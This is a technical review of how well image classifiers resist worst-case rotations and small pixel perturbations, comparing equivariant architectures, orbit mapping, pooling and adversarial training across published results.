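Yang and colleagues checked whether a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift was enough by attacking some of their networks with a finer grid of 7,500, made from 75 angles and ten shifts along each axis. Grid accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on SVHN. For instance, it fell from 70.35% to 68.28% for a network with worst-of-10 training, and from 75.89% to 74.58% for one that also had a penalty and trained on the original images. If the ten shifts were evenly spaced, they did not include zero, so the finer grid did not contain the coarser one, and an attacker who used both would lower accuracy slightly further.

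None of the networks in this check had built-in symmetry. The G-ResNet's 13-point lead over the ResNet with the same augmentation would probably remain with a finer grid. Its 0.7-point lead over worst-of-10 training is too small to interpret.

The experiments are also limited by their use of small images. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer asked why the experiments left out larger datasets such as ImageNet, and warned that results on two specialised datasets might be biased. The preprint adds CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only for ordinary networks. Their grid accuracy on it rose from 5.09% with standard training to 28.53% with random rotations, 38.21% with worst-of-10 training and 52.58% with gradient search and a penalty.

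### Combining symmetry with worst-case training

Yang and colleagues suggested combining specialised architectures with penalised worst-case training as future work. No one appears to have published the worst-case accuracy of an equivariant image network trained this way, although several studies come close. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) trains newer spatial transformers on randomly rotated, scaled and sheared images, and calls this augmentation a hard baseline to beat. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) applies adversarial training to a rotation-equivariant model, but the attacker perturbs the input values instead of rotating the image.

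In *ART-Point*, Wang, Yang and Tao (2022) train ordinary classifiers of 3D point clouds on the worst rotations that a gradient search can find. They present this as an alternative to equivariant designs and report better accuracy on both rotated and aligned shapes. Unlike points, images need interpolation and can lose their corners when rotated, so the result may not carry over to them.

The closest test on images is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. They trained 34-layer networks on the worst of five rotations between 0° and 60°, with a squared-distance penalty, and tested them on images rotated in 15° steps through the full circle. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

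| Network | Standard training, up to 60° either way | Standard training, full circle | Worst-case training, up to 60° either way | Worst-case training, full circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.4 | 31.2 | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| group convolutions | 38.5 | 26.7 | 73.8 | 55.0 |
| STN | 45.9 | 32.1 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| ETN | 56.9 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 46.1 |

With worst-case training, the group-convolution network was 2.7 points ahead of the ordinary one within 60° of upright, and the two transformer designs were well behind. Wang, Huang and colleagues do measure worst-case accuracy elsewhere in the paper, but only for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, training with 60° rotations and the penalty raised worst-case accuracy over the five rotations from 15.3% to 51.1%.

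The group-convolution network in this test cannot have been exactly invariant to quarter-turns. It scored 26.7% over the full circle and 38.5% within 60° of upright, but an invariant classifier that does best on upright images would score higher on the full circle. The accuracy of an invariant classifier repeats every 90°, so the full circle counts each of the six distinct test angles equally, while the narrower range counts the angles near 0° once and the harder ones around 30° and 45° twice. Strides or an ordinary final layer may have broken the symmetry, so the network's small lead provides little evidence about what exact symmetry would add to worst-case training.

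## How far do average and worst-case accuracy differ over the full circle?

Over the full circle of rotations, a network's average accuracy can be tens of percentage points above its worst-case accuracy, and training on rotated images closes only part of that gap. The most detailed figures come from a paper on orbit mapping by Gandikota and colleagues (posted in 2021, published in 2022). They rotated each test image through the full circle in 1° steps and counted it as correct in the worst case only if the network labelled all 360 versions correctly. This range of angles is six times as wide as in the 775-point grid attack, but the attacker cannot shift the image.

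### Gaps on three sets of images

Gandikota and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 (bird photographs) and HAM10000 (close-up images of skin lesions). They trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for the other two.

Their adversarial training used the worst of ten random rotations of each image, sometimes with the penalties of Yang and colleagues. A mixed version also trained on the unrotated image. The spatial transformer (STN) and the Equivariant Transformer (ETN) trained on randomly rotated images. Pooling runs four copies of the image, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, through one network and combines their features before the final classification. This makes any network exactly invariant to quarter-turns.

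The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy.

| Method | Clean | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 | 38.75 |
| random rotations | 85.54 | 75.99 | 44.71 | 31.28 |
| worst of 10 | 69.32 | 68.54 | 50.21 | 18.33 |
| worst of 10, squared-distance penalty | 71.25 | 70.30 | 52.29 | 18.01 |
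| worst of 10, KL penalty | 72.28 | 70.29 | 51.05 | 19.24 |
| worst of 10 and unrotated images | 91.15 | 68.37 | 17.15 | 51.22 |
| STN | 83.74 | 78.86 | 54.03 | 24.83 |
| ETN | 84.39 | 80.30 | 64.08 | 16.22 |
| pooling | 93.56 | 66.46 | 20.22 | 46.24 |
| pooling, random rotations | 91.40 | 84.65 | 67.28 | 17.37 |

The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be small because the average is low. Ordinary training has a smaller gap than pooling for this reason alone. Adversarial training narrows the gap to 18 points, partly by lowering the average. The ETN and pooling with random rotations narrow it about as much while keeping the average above 80%.

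The results for birds follow a similar pattern, while the gaps for lesions are much smaller.

| Method | Birds, clean | Birds, average | Birds, worst | Birds, gap | Lesions, clean | Lesions, average | Lesions, worst | Lesions, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 77.41 | 53.45 | 8.07 | 45.38 | 93.82 | 91.73 | 82.52 | 9.21 |
| random rotations | 69.89 | 70.12 | 41.01 | 29.11 | 93.30 | 90.81 | 82.30 | 8.51 |
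| worst of 10 | 64.54 | 64.07 | 42.82 | 21.25 | 92.28 | 91.87 | 85.04 | 6.83 |
| ETN | 64.14 | 66.95 | 52.85 | 14.10 | 92.47 | 90.85 | 84.32 | 6.53 |
| pooling | 76.80 | 74.90 | 59.04 | 15.86 | 93.19 | 91.87 | 88.16 | 3.71 |
| pooling, random rotations | 73.47 | 74.71 | 62.82 | 11.89 | 93.39 | 91.87 | 88.12 | 3.75 |

Skin lesions have no natural "up", so the training images already show them in all orientations. Adding random rotations didn't improve worst-case accuracy on them, whereas pooling raised it by 5.6 points. (The STN is missing here because it did no better than random rotations on either dataset.)

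### Why pooling leaves an opening

Pooling has the same weakness as a p4 network at angles between quarter-turns. For an image turned by 20°, it combines copies at 20°, 110°, 200° and 290°, none of which it used for the upright image, so the two results may differ. Without rotated training images, the network misclassified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images at one or more angles.

Over the full circle, invariance to quarter turns reduces the range of distinct angles to 45° either way. Among networks trained with random rotations, pooling over the four quarter turns raised worst-case accuracy by 22.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.8 on birds. Some of this gain may come from combining four views of each image, which also takes four times the computation.

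### Orbit mapping step by step

Orbit mapping aims to remove the intermediate angles as well by turning every image to a standard orientation before classifying it. Gandikota and colleagues choose the orientation from the image's gradients, which are arrows pointing in the direction in which brightness increases fastest at each point.

The method blurs the image slightly, interpolates between the pixels to get a continuous image, and sums the gradients along two circles around the centre, with radii of 0.05 and 0.4 times the image width. It then rotates the image until the summed gradient points up, and an ordinary network classifies the result. The network is usually also trained on images rotated this way.

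Suppose the summed arrow of a photograph points right. The method turns the photograph 90° anticlockwise so that the arrow points up. If an attacker has already turned the photograph 20° anticlockwise, the method turns it only 70° more. The total is 90° in both cases, so the network receives the same picture.

To prove this for continuous images, write u for the image, r(α) for the rotation matrix and v(z) = u(r(α)z) for the rotated image. The chain rule gives ∇v(z) = r(α)ᵀ ∇u(r(α)z). Rotating a circle Z about its centre leaves it unchanged, so

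∫_Z ∇v(z) dz = r(α)ᵀ ∫_Z ∇u(z) dz.

The summed arrow therefore turns by the same angle as the image. Unless the arrow has zero length, it points up in only one version in the orbit, and the method always selects that version. This holds at every angle and for any network that classifies the selected version.

Interpolation on a pixel grid changes the gradients slightly, which affects the chosen orientation more when the arrow is short. If interpolation adds a sideways error of 1, the orientation is off by about 6° for an arrow of length 10 and by 45° for an arrow of length 1. Gandikota and colleagues measured how much the chosen orientation varied as they rotated each CIFAR-10 image. The standard deviation was below 4° for over 44% of images and below 10° for over 78%, so the orientation was rather unstable for up to 22% of them.

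Some instability may be unavoidable. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no continuous rule can put every set of points into a standard position under rotations and reflections if there are more points than dimensions. The theorem isn't about photographs, but the gradient rule jumps similarly when the summed arrow shrinks to zero and reappears pointing the other way.

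Lost corners can also change the chosen orientation. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) notes this problem in a method that predicts the orientation with a neural network. The gradient method should avoid most of it because its two circles stay inside the frame at every angle, but the classifier still receives an image with damaged corners.

### What orbit mapping gains

Orbit mapping in both training and testing raised worst-case accuracy in every comparison. The last column gives the same method's worst-case accuracy without orbit mapping.

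| Images | Method | Clean | Average | Worst | Gap | Worst without mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary training | 87.99 | 84.12 | 68.60 | 15.52 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | random rotations | 85.40 | 81.82 | 71.09 | 10.73 | 44.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | pooling | 91.94 | 88.77 | 76.26 | 12.51 | 20.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | pooling, random rotations | 90.47 | 87.92 | 80.07 | 7.85 | 67.28 |
| birds | ordinary training | 71.19 | 71.56 | 58.80 | 12.76 | 8.07 |
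| birds | random rotations | 70.35 | 70.72 | 57.54 | 13.18 | 41.01 |
| birds | pooling | 76.82 | 77.18 | 69.19 | 7.99 | 59.04 |
| birds | pooling, random rotations | 74.78 | 75.89 | 67.78 | 8.11 | 62.82 |
| lesions | ordinary training | 93.31 | 91.38 | 87.96 | 3.42 | 82.52 |
| lesions | random rotations | 93.41 | 92.13 | 88.55 | 3.58 | 82.30 |
| lesions | pooling | 93.83 | 92.05 | 89.81 | 2.24 | 88.16 |
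| lesions | pooling, random rotations | 93.68 | 92.78 | 89.30 | 3.48 | 88.12 |

With ordinary training, orbit mapping lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and on bird images. The method turns all rotated versions of one photograph to the same orientation, but two different cars may end up at different angles, so the classifier can no longer rely on cars being upright.

That is one reason random rotations in training can still help. They also prepare the classifier for errors in the chosen orientation and for the effects of interpolation. On CIFAR-10, they added 2.5 points to the worst-case accuracy of orbit mapping alone and 3.8 points when it was combined with pooling. On birds, they lowered it slightly in both cases.

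The network also needs to be trained on mapped images. When Gandikota and colleagues added orbit mapping only at test time to the CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations, its worst-case accuracy rose from 44.71% to 52.18%, but its average accuracy fell from 75.99% to 69.31%. The average may have fallen because the network was never trained on images interpolated twice.

Steerable networks, tested on rotated MNIST, were the only ones in the study with equivariance built into their layers. They used either 4 or 16 orientations, plus reflections in the early layers.

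| Orientations | Training | Clean | Average | Worst | Worst with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ordinary | 98.73 | 98.61 | 96.84 | 98.31 |
| 4 | random rotations | 99.19 | 99.11 | 98.39 | 98.60 |
| 16 | ordinary | 99.16 | 99.02 | 98.19 | 98.82 |
| 16 | random rotations | 99.31 | 99.27 | 98.89 | 99.04 |

The gaps are below 2 percentage points, but the images are easy to classify, and the training digits already appear at all angles. The network with 4 orientations and ordinary training misclassified 1.4% of digits on average and 3.2% in the worst case. With orbit mapping, this network was slightly more robust than the one with 16 orientations and took about a ninth of the time to train.

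### Does digital rotation exaggerate the problem?

Gandikota and colleagues caution that tests like their own may overstate the danger. They suspect that the remaining gap on images comes from interpolation artifacts, which are more common in digitally rotated images than in photographs of a rotated object, because a camera samples the scene only once. Digital rotation can also leave black corners, which such photographs don't have.

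In their results, worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the type of interpolation. On CIFAR-10, the network with orbit mapping and ordinary training reached 68.60% under bilinear interpolation and 74.49% under bicubic interpolation, which uses more of the surrounding pixels. Under nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, it reached 34.57%. A network trained on random rotations without orbit mapping reached 45.50%, so even the ranking of the two defences depends on the interpolation. Using both defences gave 66.22% under nearest-neighbour interpolation. The gap between interpolation types remains on the higher-resolution bird images, where orbit mapping with ordinary training reached 58.80% under bilinear and 40.63% under nearest-neighbour interpolation.

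Average accuracy is less sensitive to the interpolation method than worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation raised orbit mapping's average accuracy by 2.5 points and its worst-case accuracy by 5.9. *Equivariant Wavelets* (2021), which classifies digits with fixed filters instead of learned ones, found that a more accurate interpolation raised mean accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

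Point clouds, which describe an object by the coordinates of points on its surface, are a useful control because rotating them requires no interpolation. Gandikota and colleagues rotated each cloud to align its main axes with the coordinate axes, then classified it with PointNet, a standard network for such data. Clean, average and worst-case accuracy were all 75.36%. Training with random rotations instead of alignment gave 63.93%, 64.75% and 45.53%, respectively. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can therefore disappear when there is no pixel grid, although ordinary training without alignment gave a higher clean accuracy of 85.31%.

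The objection is reasonable for objects that happen to lie at an angle in front of a camera. It is weaker for an attacker who edits image files, since they can choose the most damaging interpolation. Orbit mapping also resamples every image itself, even one straight from a camera. Even with perfect images, pooling would still have no guarantee at 20°.

### Architecture or training?

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that enforcing invariance through orbit mapping consistently works better than training alone, and that combining the two can help further. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network with good training beat a group-equivariant one on the worst rotation and shift.

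The angle range explains part of the disagreement, since quarter-turn symmetry reduces the attacker's options over the full circle but not within 30° of upright. A wider range also makes training less likely to find the worst angle for each image, because ten random draws average one per 36° over the full circle, compared with one per 6° within 30° of upright.

The studies also tested different architectures. On photographs, Gandikota and colleagues tested pooling, learned transformers and orbit mapping, but not group convolutions, so their results give little evidence about whether a p4 network would beat good training on photographs.

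The trained baseline was also much weaker. With worst-of-10 training, Yang and colleagues reached 91.78% clean and 70.97% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Gandikota and colleagues reached 69.32% clean and 50.21% worst-case accuracy over the circle. A wider range of angles is harder to learn, but a loss of 25 points on upright images suggests that better tuning could have helped. A network trained on both unrotated images and random rotations with several kinds of interpolation kept 92.42% clean accuracy and reached 48.07% in the worst case. Adversarial training was only 2 points better in the worst case and took four times as long per epoch as ordinary training.

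A newer study of point clouds used stronger training and still found an advantage for built-in invariance over the full circle. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, rotated objects in 10° steps about four axes. They trained every network with a penalty for changes in its internal features when the object was rotated, made noisy or partly hidden. The best invariant network scored between 90.7% and 94.7% at every angle. Five ordinary networks, trained with rotations of up to 270° in either direction, scored on average 3.7 to 10.4 points lower.

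The deficit hardly varied with the angle and was present even for unrotated objects. Wide augmentation had removed the especially bad angles but lowered accuracy everywhere. For one network, clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7%. Hölzl and colleagues likewise found that augmentation with quarter-turns lowered accuracy on images.

Chowdhury and colleagues report accuracy at each angle, which gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because different objects may be misclassified at different angles.

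### Newer canonicalizers

Recent work on canonicalization mostly has the same limitation. No one appears to have published accuracy at each image's worst angle for a steerable network or an image canonicalizer in 2025 or 2026. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* comes closest for steerable networks. It measures equivariance error every 5° around the circle and finds that rotation augmentation still improves accuracy.

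In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) use two large pretrained image models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, to choose an image's orientation. Their method generates rotated candidates, scores how typical each one looks, and classifies the most typical. If the candidates include every rotation, a rotated image produces the same set of candidates and therefore the same choice. With only eight candidates 45° apart, an image turned by 20° produces eight different candidates, so the prediction can change, as it can with pooling. Singhal and colleagues also point out that the classifier may do poorly on the chosen view even when the choice is invariant. Their results for rotations in the image plane are averages.

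Other canonicalizers learn to predict the correction. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) notes that a predictor with quarter-turn symmetry can correct an image only by multiples of 90°, which can leave it up to 45° from upright. In tests with both rotation and scaling, its method was more robust than every alternative except training with augmentation. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) uses only a fixed set of rotations because earlier learned canonicalizers struggled with continuous ones.

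Searching for the best orientation can also lower accuracy on images that were never rotated. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tries several orientations of each digit and keeps the one with the most confident prediction. Accuracy rose sharply under extreme rotations but fell on upright digits, where the most confident prediction sometimes came from a wrong orientation.

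## Does rotation symmetry protect against small pixel changes?

Exact rotation symmetry makes an image and its rotated copies equally easy to attack with small pixel changes, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is hard to attack. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network with quarter-turn symmetry resisted such attacks almost as well as one trained on them. The paper's theory doesn't explain this result, and its tests may have overstated the network's resistance.

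### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is a one-step attack that changes an image x to x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the network's loss L.

Goodfellow and colleagues think the attack works because networks behave almost linearly. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values with weights w_i, the attack changes it by ε Σ|w_i|. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With ε = 0.01 and weights of size 0.05, the score changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.03, because most of its effects cancel.

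Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recalculates the gradient each time:

x^{t+1} = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x^t, y))).

Here y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Suppose that raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the loss but raising it further reduces it. With ε = 0.03, FGSM moves the pixel straight to 0.53, whereas PGD with steps of 0.01 can reverse direction at 0.51.

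PGD's strength depends on its step size α and number of steps. If α times the number of steps is less than the budget ε, the attack can't use the whole budget. Kamath and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and take ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, or 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST.

Adversarial training runs such an attack on each training image and trains on the perturbed image as usual. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* justifies this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss.

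### The same weakness in every orientation

Kamath and colleagues point out what exact invariance implies for these attacks. Let T be a quarter-turn and f a classifier with f(Tx) = f(x) for every image. Suppose a perturbation δ within the budget fools f on x, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Turning the perturbed picture turns the image and the perturbation together, so

f(Tx + Tδ) = f(T(x + δ)) = f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) = f(Tx).

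The turned perturbation therefore fools the classifier on the turned image. It also stays within the budget, because a quarter-turn moves pixel values without changing them. The same argument works in reverse, so the smallest budget that fools the classifier is the same for all four orientations of an image.

For an ordinary network, that smallest budget might be 0.004 for the upright image and 0.010, 0.007 and 0.012 for the other three. An invariant network has the same value for all four, but that value could be 0.002 or 0.020.

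The invariant network's equal vulnerability at every orientation helps against an attacker who can rotate the image before changing its pixels. The attacker would gain nothing from the rotation, whereas against the ordinary network they would choose its weakest orientation, at 0.004.

Only half of the argument holds at 20°, where rotation needs interpolation. Each value of the rotated perturbation is a weighted average of original values, so the perturbation still fits the budget. If a network were invariant even to interpolated rotations, the rotated image would be at least as easy to attack as the original. This does not imply that the original is as easy to attack as the rotated image, because no rotation exactly undoes the interpolation.

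### Symmetry in a linear classifier

Symmetry can either increase or reduce vulnerability to small pixel changes, as a linear classifier for 2×2-pixel images shows. The classifier multiplies each pixel's value, measured from mid-grey, by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total as the label. A quarter-turn moves each value one place around the square, so a rotation-invariant linear classifier must give all four pixels the same weight. Averaging an ordinary linear classifier's weights over the four turns produces an invariant classifier.

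The attacker can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Dividing the score by that sum gives the ε needed to flip the label.

| Task | Weights | Score | Sum of sizes | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright or dark dot at top left | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the same, averaged weights | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| all bright or all dark | 2, −1, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
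| the same, averaged weights | 0.5 each | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first task, averaging spreads weight onto three pixels that carry no information, which cuts the budget the attacker needs to a quarter. In the second, it cancels useless weights, which doubles the budget the attacker needs. But an ordinary classifier could also have learned equal weights in the second task, so symmetry improves robustness there only if training would otherwise have missed them.

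*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) analyses the dot task for shifts. A linear classifier that is invariant to every shift can use only the average brightness of the picture. For images of d pixels, this reduces the straight-line distance it can use to separate the two classes from 2 to 2/√d, which is about 0.06 at 32×32 pixels. Trained neural networks behaved much as this calculation predicts.

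The effect of shift invariance depends on the data. In one artificial task, each class consisted of 50 random patterns at right angles to each other. The nearest adversarial example found was on average 0.033 away for a shift-invariant network and 0.113 away for a fully connected one, which has no built-in symmetry. In another task, the classes were waves of different frequencies, and the invariant network was more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. Every shifted copy of a wave is a mixture of one sine and one cosine, so shift invariance adds few new patterns for the network to handle.

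Singla and colleagues varied the padding around images of handwritten digits to make one network design more or less shift-invariant. As the share of predictions unchanged by a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, accuracy under PGD attack fell. None of these experiments involved rotations, which have much smaller orbits, but they rule out the general claim that more symmetry means more resistance to pixel changes.

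### A symmetric network without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues started from ordinary CNNs with 4 or 10 convolutional layers and added symmetry in several ways:

- The parallel design replaces the first layer with an ordinary branch and a p4 branch, and passes both sets of features to the remaining ordinary layers. A larger version has a third branch, which applies one convolution to several resized copies of the image.
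- The weighted design has the same three branches but adds up their features with learned weights.
- The cascaded design puts the different kinds of layer one after another. The paper gives two different orders for them, and one begins with an ordinary layer, which would generally break the rotation symmetry at once.
- The fully equivariant design uses p4 convolutions throughout.

The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the fully equivariant networks and their ordinary counterparts, all without adversarial training. The figures for the ordinary networks come from Wang and colleagues' slides.

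| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.10 | PGD, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, 4 layers | 29.3 | 3.03 | 18.47 | 0.01 | 15.35 | 0.00 |
| p4, 4 layers | 65.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 15.9 | 38.0 | 7.0 |
| ordinary, 10 layers | 33.2 | 11.0 | 18.60 | 0.14 | 12.93 | 0.00 |
| p4, 10 layers | 73.01 | 64.96 | 60.23 | 37.80 | 44.93 | 12.46 |

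If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual test budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. At 0.03, the 10-layer p4 network scored 52.37% under PGD, which is unusually high for a network that never trained on attacked images.

Wang and colleagues compared this p4 network with an ordinary CNN that, unlike it, had PGD adversarial training. Under the PGD attack, the adversarially trained CNN was more accurate, with 67.0% against 64.96% at ε = 0.01, 54.0% against 52.37% at 0.03, and 42.1% against 37.80% at 0.05. Under the weaker FGSM attack, the p4 network led by 1 point at 0.03 and by 3 points at 0.05. The paper doesn't report the budget used in adversarial training or any accuracy on unperturbed images, so it is hard to judge how good the trained baseline was.

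### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain the gain. Write m(x) for the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival. Theorem 1 states that, for every g in the group,

‖∇m(gx)‖ = ‖∇m(x)‖.

This follows from the chain rule, because rotating an image rotates the gradient with it. The margin is therefore equally steep at all four rotations of an image, but it could be very steep at all of them. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same at every image, so in the 2×2 example even the asymmetric classifier with weights 2, −1, 1 and 0 satisfies the equation.

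Wang and colleagues connect Theorem 1 to CLEVER, a method that estimates a safe budget by dividing the margin by the steepest slope found near the image. They conclude that symmetry gives "tighter" certified bounds, but the theorem implies only that the estimate is the same for each version of an image. The last step of the proof also equates the steepest slope anywhere near the orbit with the slope at x. This is wrong in general, because the margin can become steeper a short distance away. The experiments include no CLEVER scores that would show larger safe budgets.

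Theorem 2 splits a perturbation into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. According to the theorem, the gradient changes far more in response to the perpendicular part. For the p4 networks in the experiments, the whole perturbation counts as perpendicular. The orbit of an image is just its four quarter-turn versions, which are isolated points, so there is no direction along the orbit.

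A network symmetric under rotation by any angle would have such a direction, but only one among 3,072. The theorem would still be false as stated. An invariant linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so neither part of the perturbation changes the gradient.

Even a corrected version of Theorem 2 would not explain resistance to pixel noise, because a stable gradient along the orbit matters for rotations, but a pixel attacker can change the image in all the other directions. Wang and colleagues write that equivariant networks remain susceptible in those directions.

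Averaging is a more plausible mechanism, which the paper also discusses. If a network averages its scores over the four rotations of an image, its gradient is the average of four gradients, each rotated back to the original orientation. Opposing parts of these gradients cancel out, which makes the network less sensitive. This happened in the second linear task, but in the first, averaging reduced the score by more than it reduced the sensitivity. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a deep network.

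### Is rotation symmetry the cause?

Several of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that something other than rotation symmetry produced much of the gain. The 10-layer parallel network with rotation and scale branches scored 64.82% under PGD at ε = 0.01, almost exactly the same as the fully equivariant network. Yet the parallel network differs from an ordinary CNN only in its first layer, which still includes an ordinary branch. The network as a whole has no quarter-turn symmetry, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it.

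The weighted design has the same three branches, yet PGD reduced its accuracy to almost zero at larger budgets. The cascaded design, which also contains a p4 layer, did just as badly. So how the network combines its features seems to matter at least as much as whether some of them are equivariant.

On CIFAR-100 under PGD at ε = 0.01, Wang and colleagues' ordinary network scored 2.49%. Adding a rotation branch raised this to 24.72%, a scale branch to 21.34%, and both to 29.62%. The scale branch gave 85% of the rotation branch's gain, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 doesn't cover scaling. They don't report results for a control network with a second ordinary branch of the same size, which would show how much of the gain comes from extra features alone.

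Adding layers also helped the ordinary CNN, whose accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 3.03% with 4 layers to 11.0% with 10. The effect of depth is therefore less distinctive than Wang and colleagues suggest. They contrast their results with ordinary CNNs, where they say more layers often increase vulnerability.

The strangest results are for CIFAR-10C, a version of the test set with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over all 19 kinds.

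| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 7.28 | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| parallel, rotation | 13.59 | 3.28 | 0.81 |
| parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| weighted, rotation and scale | 3.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| cascaded | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The network with rotation and scale branches was the most robust of these five on undamaged images, but at ε = 0.01 it did worse than the ordinary network on every kind of damage. Its accuracy was just 8.38% even on images where only the brightness had changed. The parallel network with only a rotation branch still did better than the ordinary one, but it was hardly robust either, with an accuracy of 13.59%.

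A network that really tolerated a change of 0.01 in every pixel would be unlikely to lose nearly all of that tolerance on a brighter photograph. The paper doesn't specify the attack or network depth for CIFAR-10C, so these may have differed between the two experiments. If they didn't, either the robustness on undamaged images is extremely fragile or the attack on those images was too weak.

### How strong was the attack?

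PGD can fail even when an adversarial perturbation exists within the budget. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Most tiny changes then leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. Changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 can still alter the label, because the rounded value goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

This problem is known as gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it. They also describe typical warning signs, for example that a one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or that a larger budget may fail to produce more errors. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) names another strong sign: attacks without access to the network's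 gradients succeed where gradient attacks fail.

The p4 networks pass the two checks for gradient masking that the published figures allow. PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every budget, and accuracy kept falling as ε grew. Accuracy under PGD also fell between ε = 0.05 and 0.10, so the attack evidently had enough steps to move pixels by more than 0.05. But Wang and colleagues report no attack that works without gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual checks miss some cases of masking, so passing them would not rule it out.

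The paper also doesn't state how many steps PGD took, how large they were, or whether the attack restarted from several random points.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that reduces the need for such choices. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks, just as grid accuracy requires a correct label under every rotation and shift.

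Wang and colleagues tested only FGSM and PGD, so the network's 64.96% and the adversarially trained network's 67.0% are both upper limits on worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.01. If one limit is much looser than the other, the near-tie between the two networks could disappear under a stronger attack.

### Attacks that don't use the network's gradients

Two other studies attacked rotation-equivariant classifiers without using their gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the results. In *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed a single pixel in each of 3,542 galaxy images. They found each change with an evolutionary search that started with 400 candidates per image and improved them over 200 rounds. This attack doesn't limit how far the pixel's value can move, so it tests a different weakness from an L-infinity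 perturbation.

The search fooled the ordinary CNN on 3.60% of the images. Among the equivariant networks, it fooled those with two or four rotations on 1.90%, the one with eight on 2.35% and the one with sixteen on 3.15%. The lowest rate was 1.75%, for a network with two rotations and reflections.

A little symmetry appears to have halved the success rate, but a lot made almost no difference. Pandya and colleagues also built a control network with the same equivariant software but no rotations or reflections. Its rate was 3.60%, the same as the CNN's, although it classified unaltered images more accurately than the CNN did. This suggests that the other networks' lower rates aren't due only to better accuracy. However, all the rates are low, and a more thorough search might have changed them and the ranking.

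The equivariant networks had a much clearer advantage against random noise. When Pandya and colleagues added noise at 50% of the image's signal, the network with sixteen rotations and reflections kept 89.67% accuracy, compared with 66.43% for the CNN. Random noise isn't chosen to cause errors, so these figures measure average rather than worst-case accuracy.

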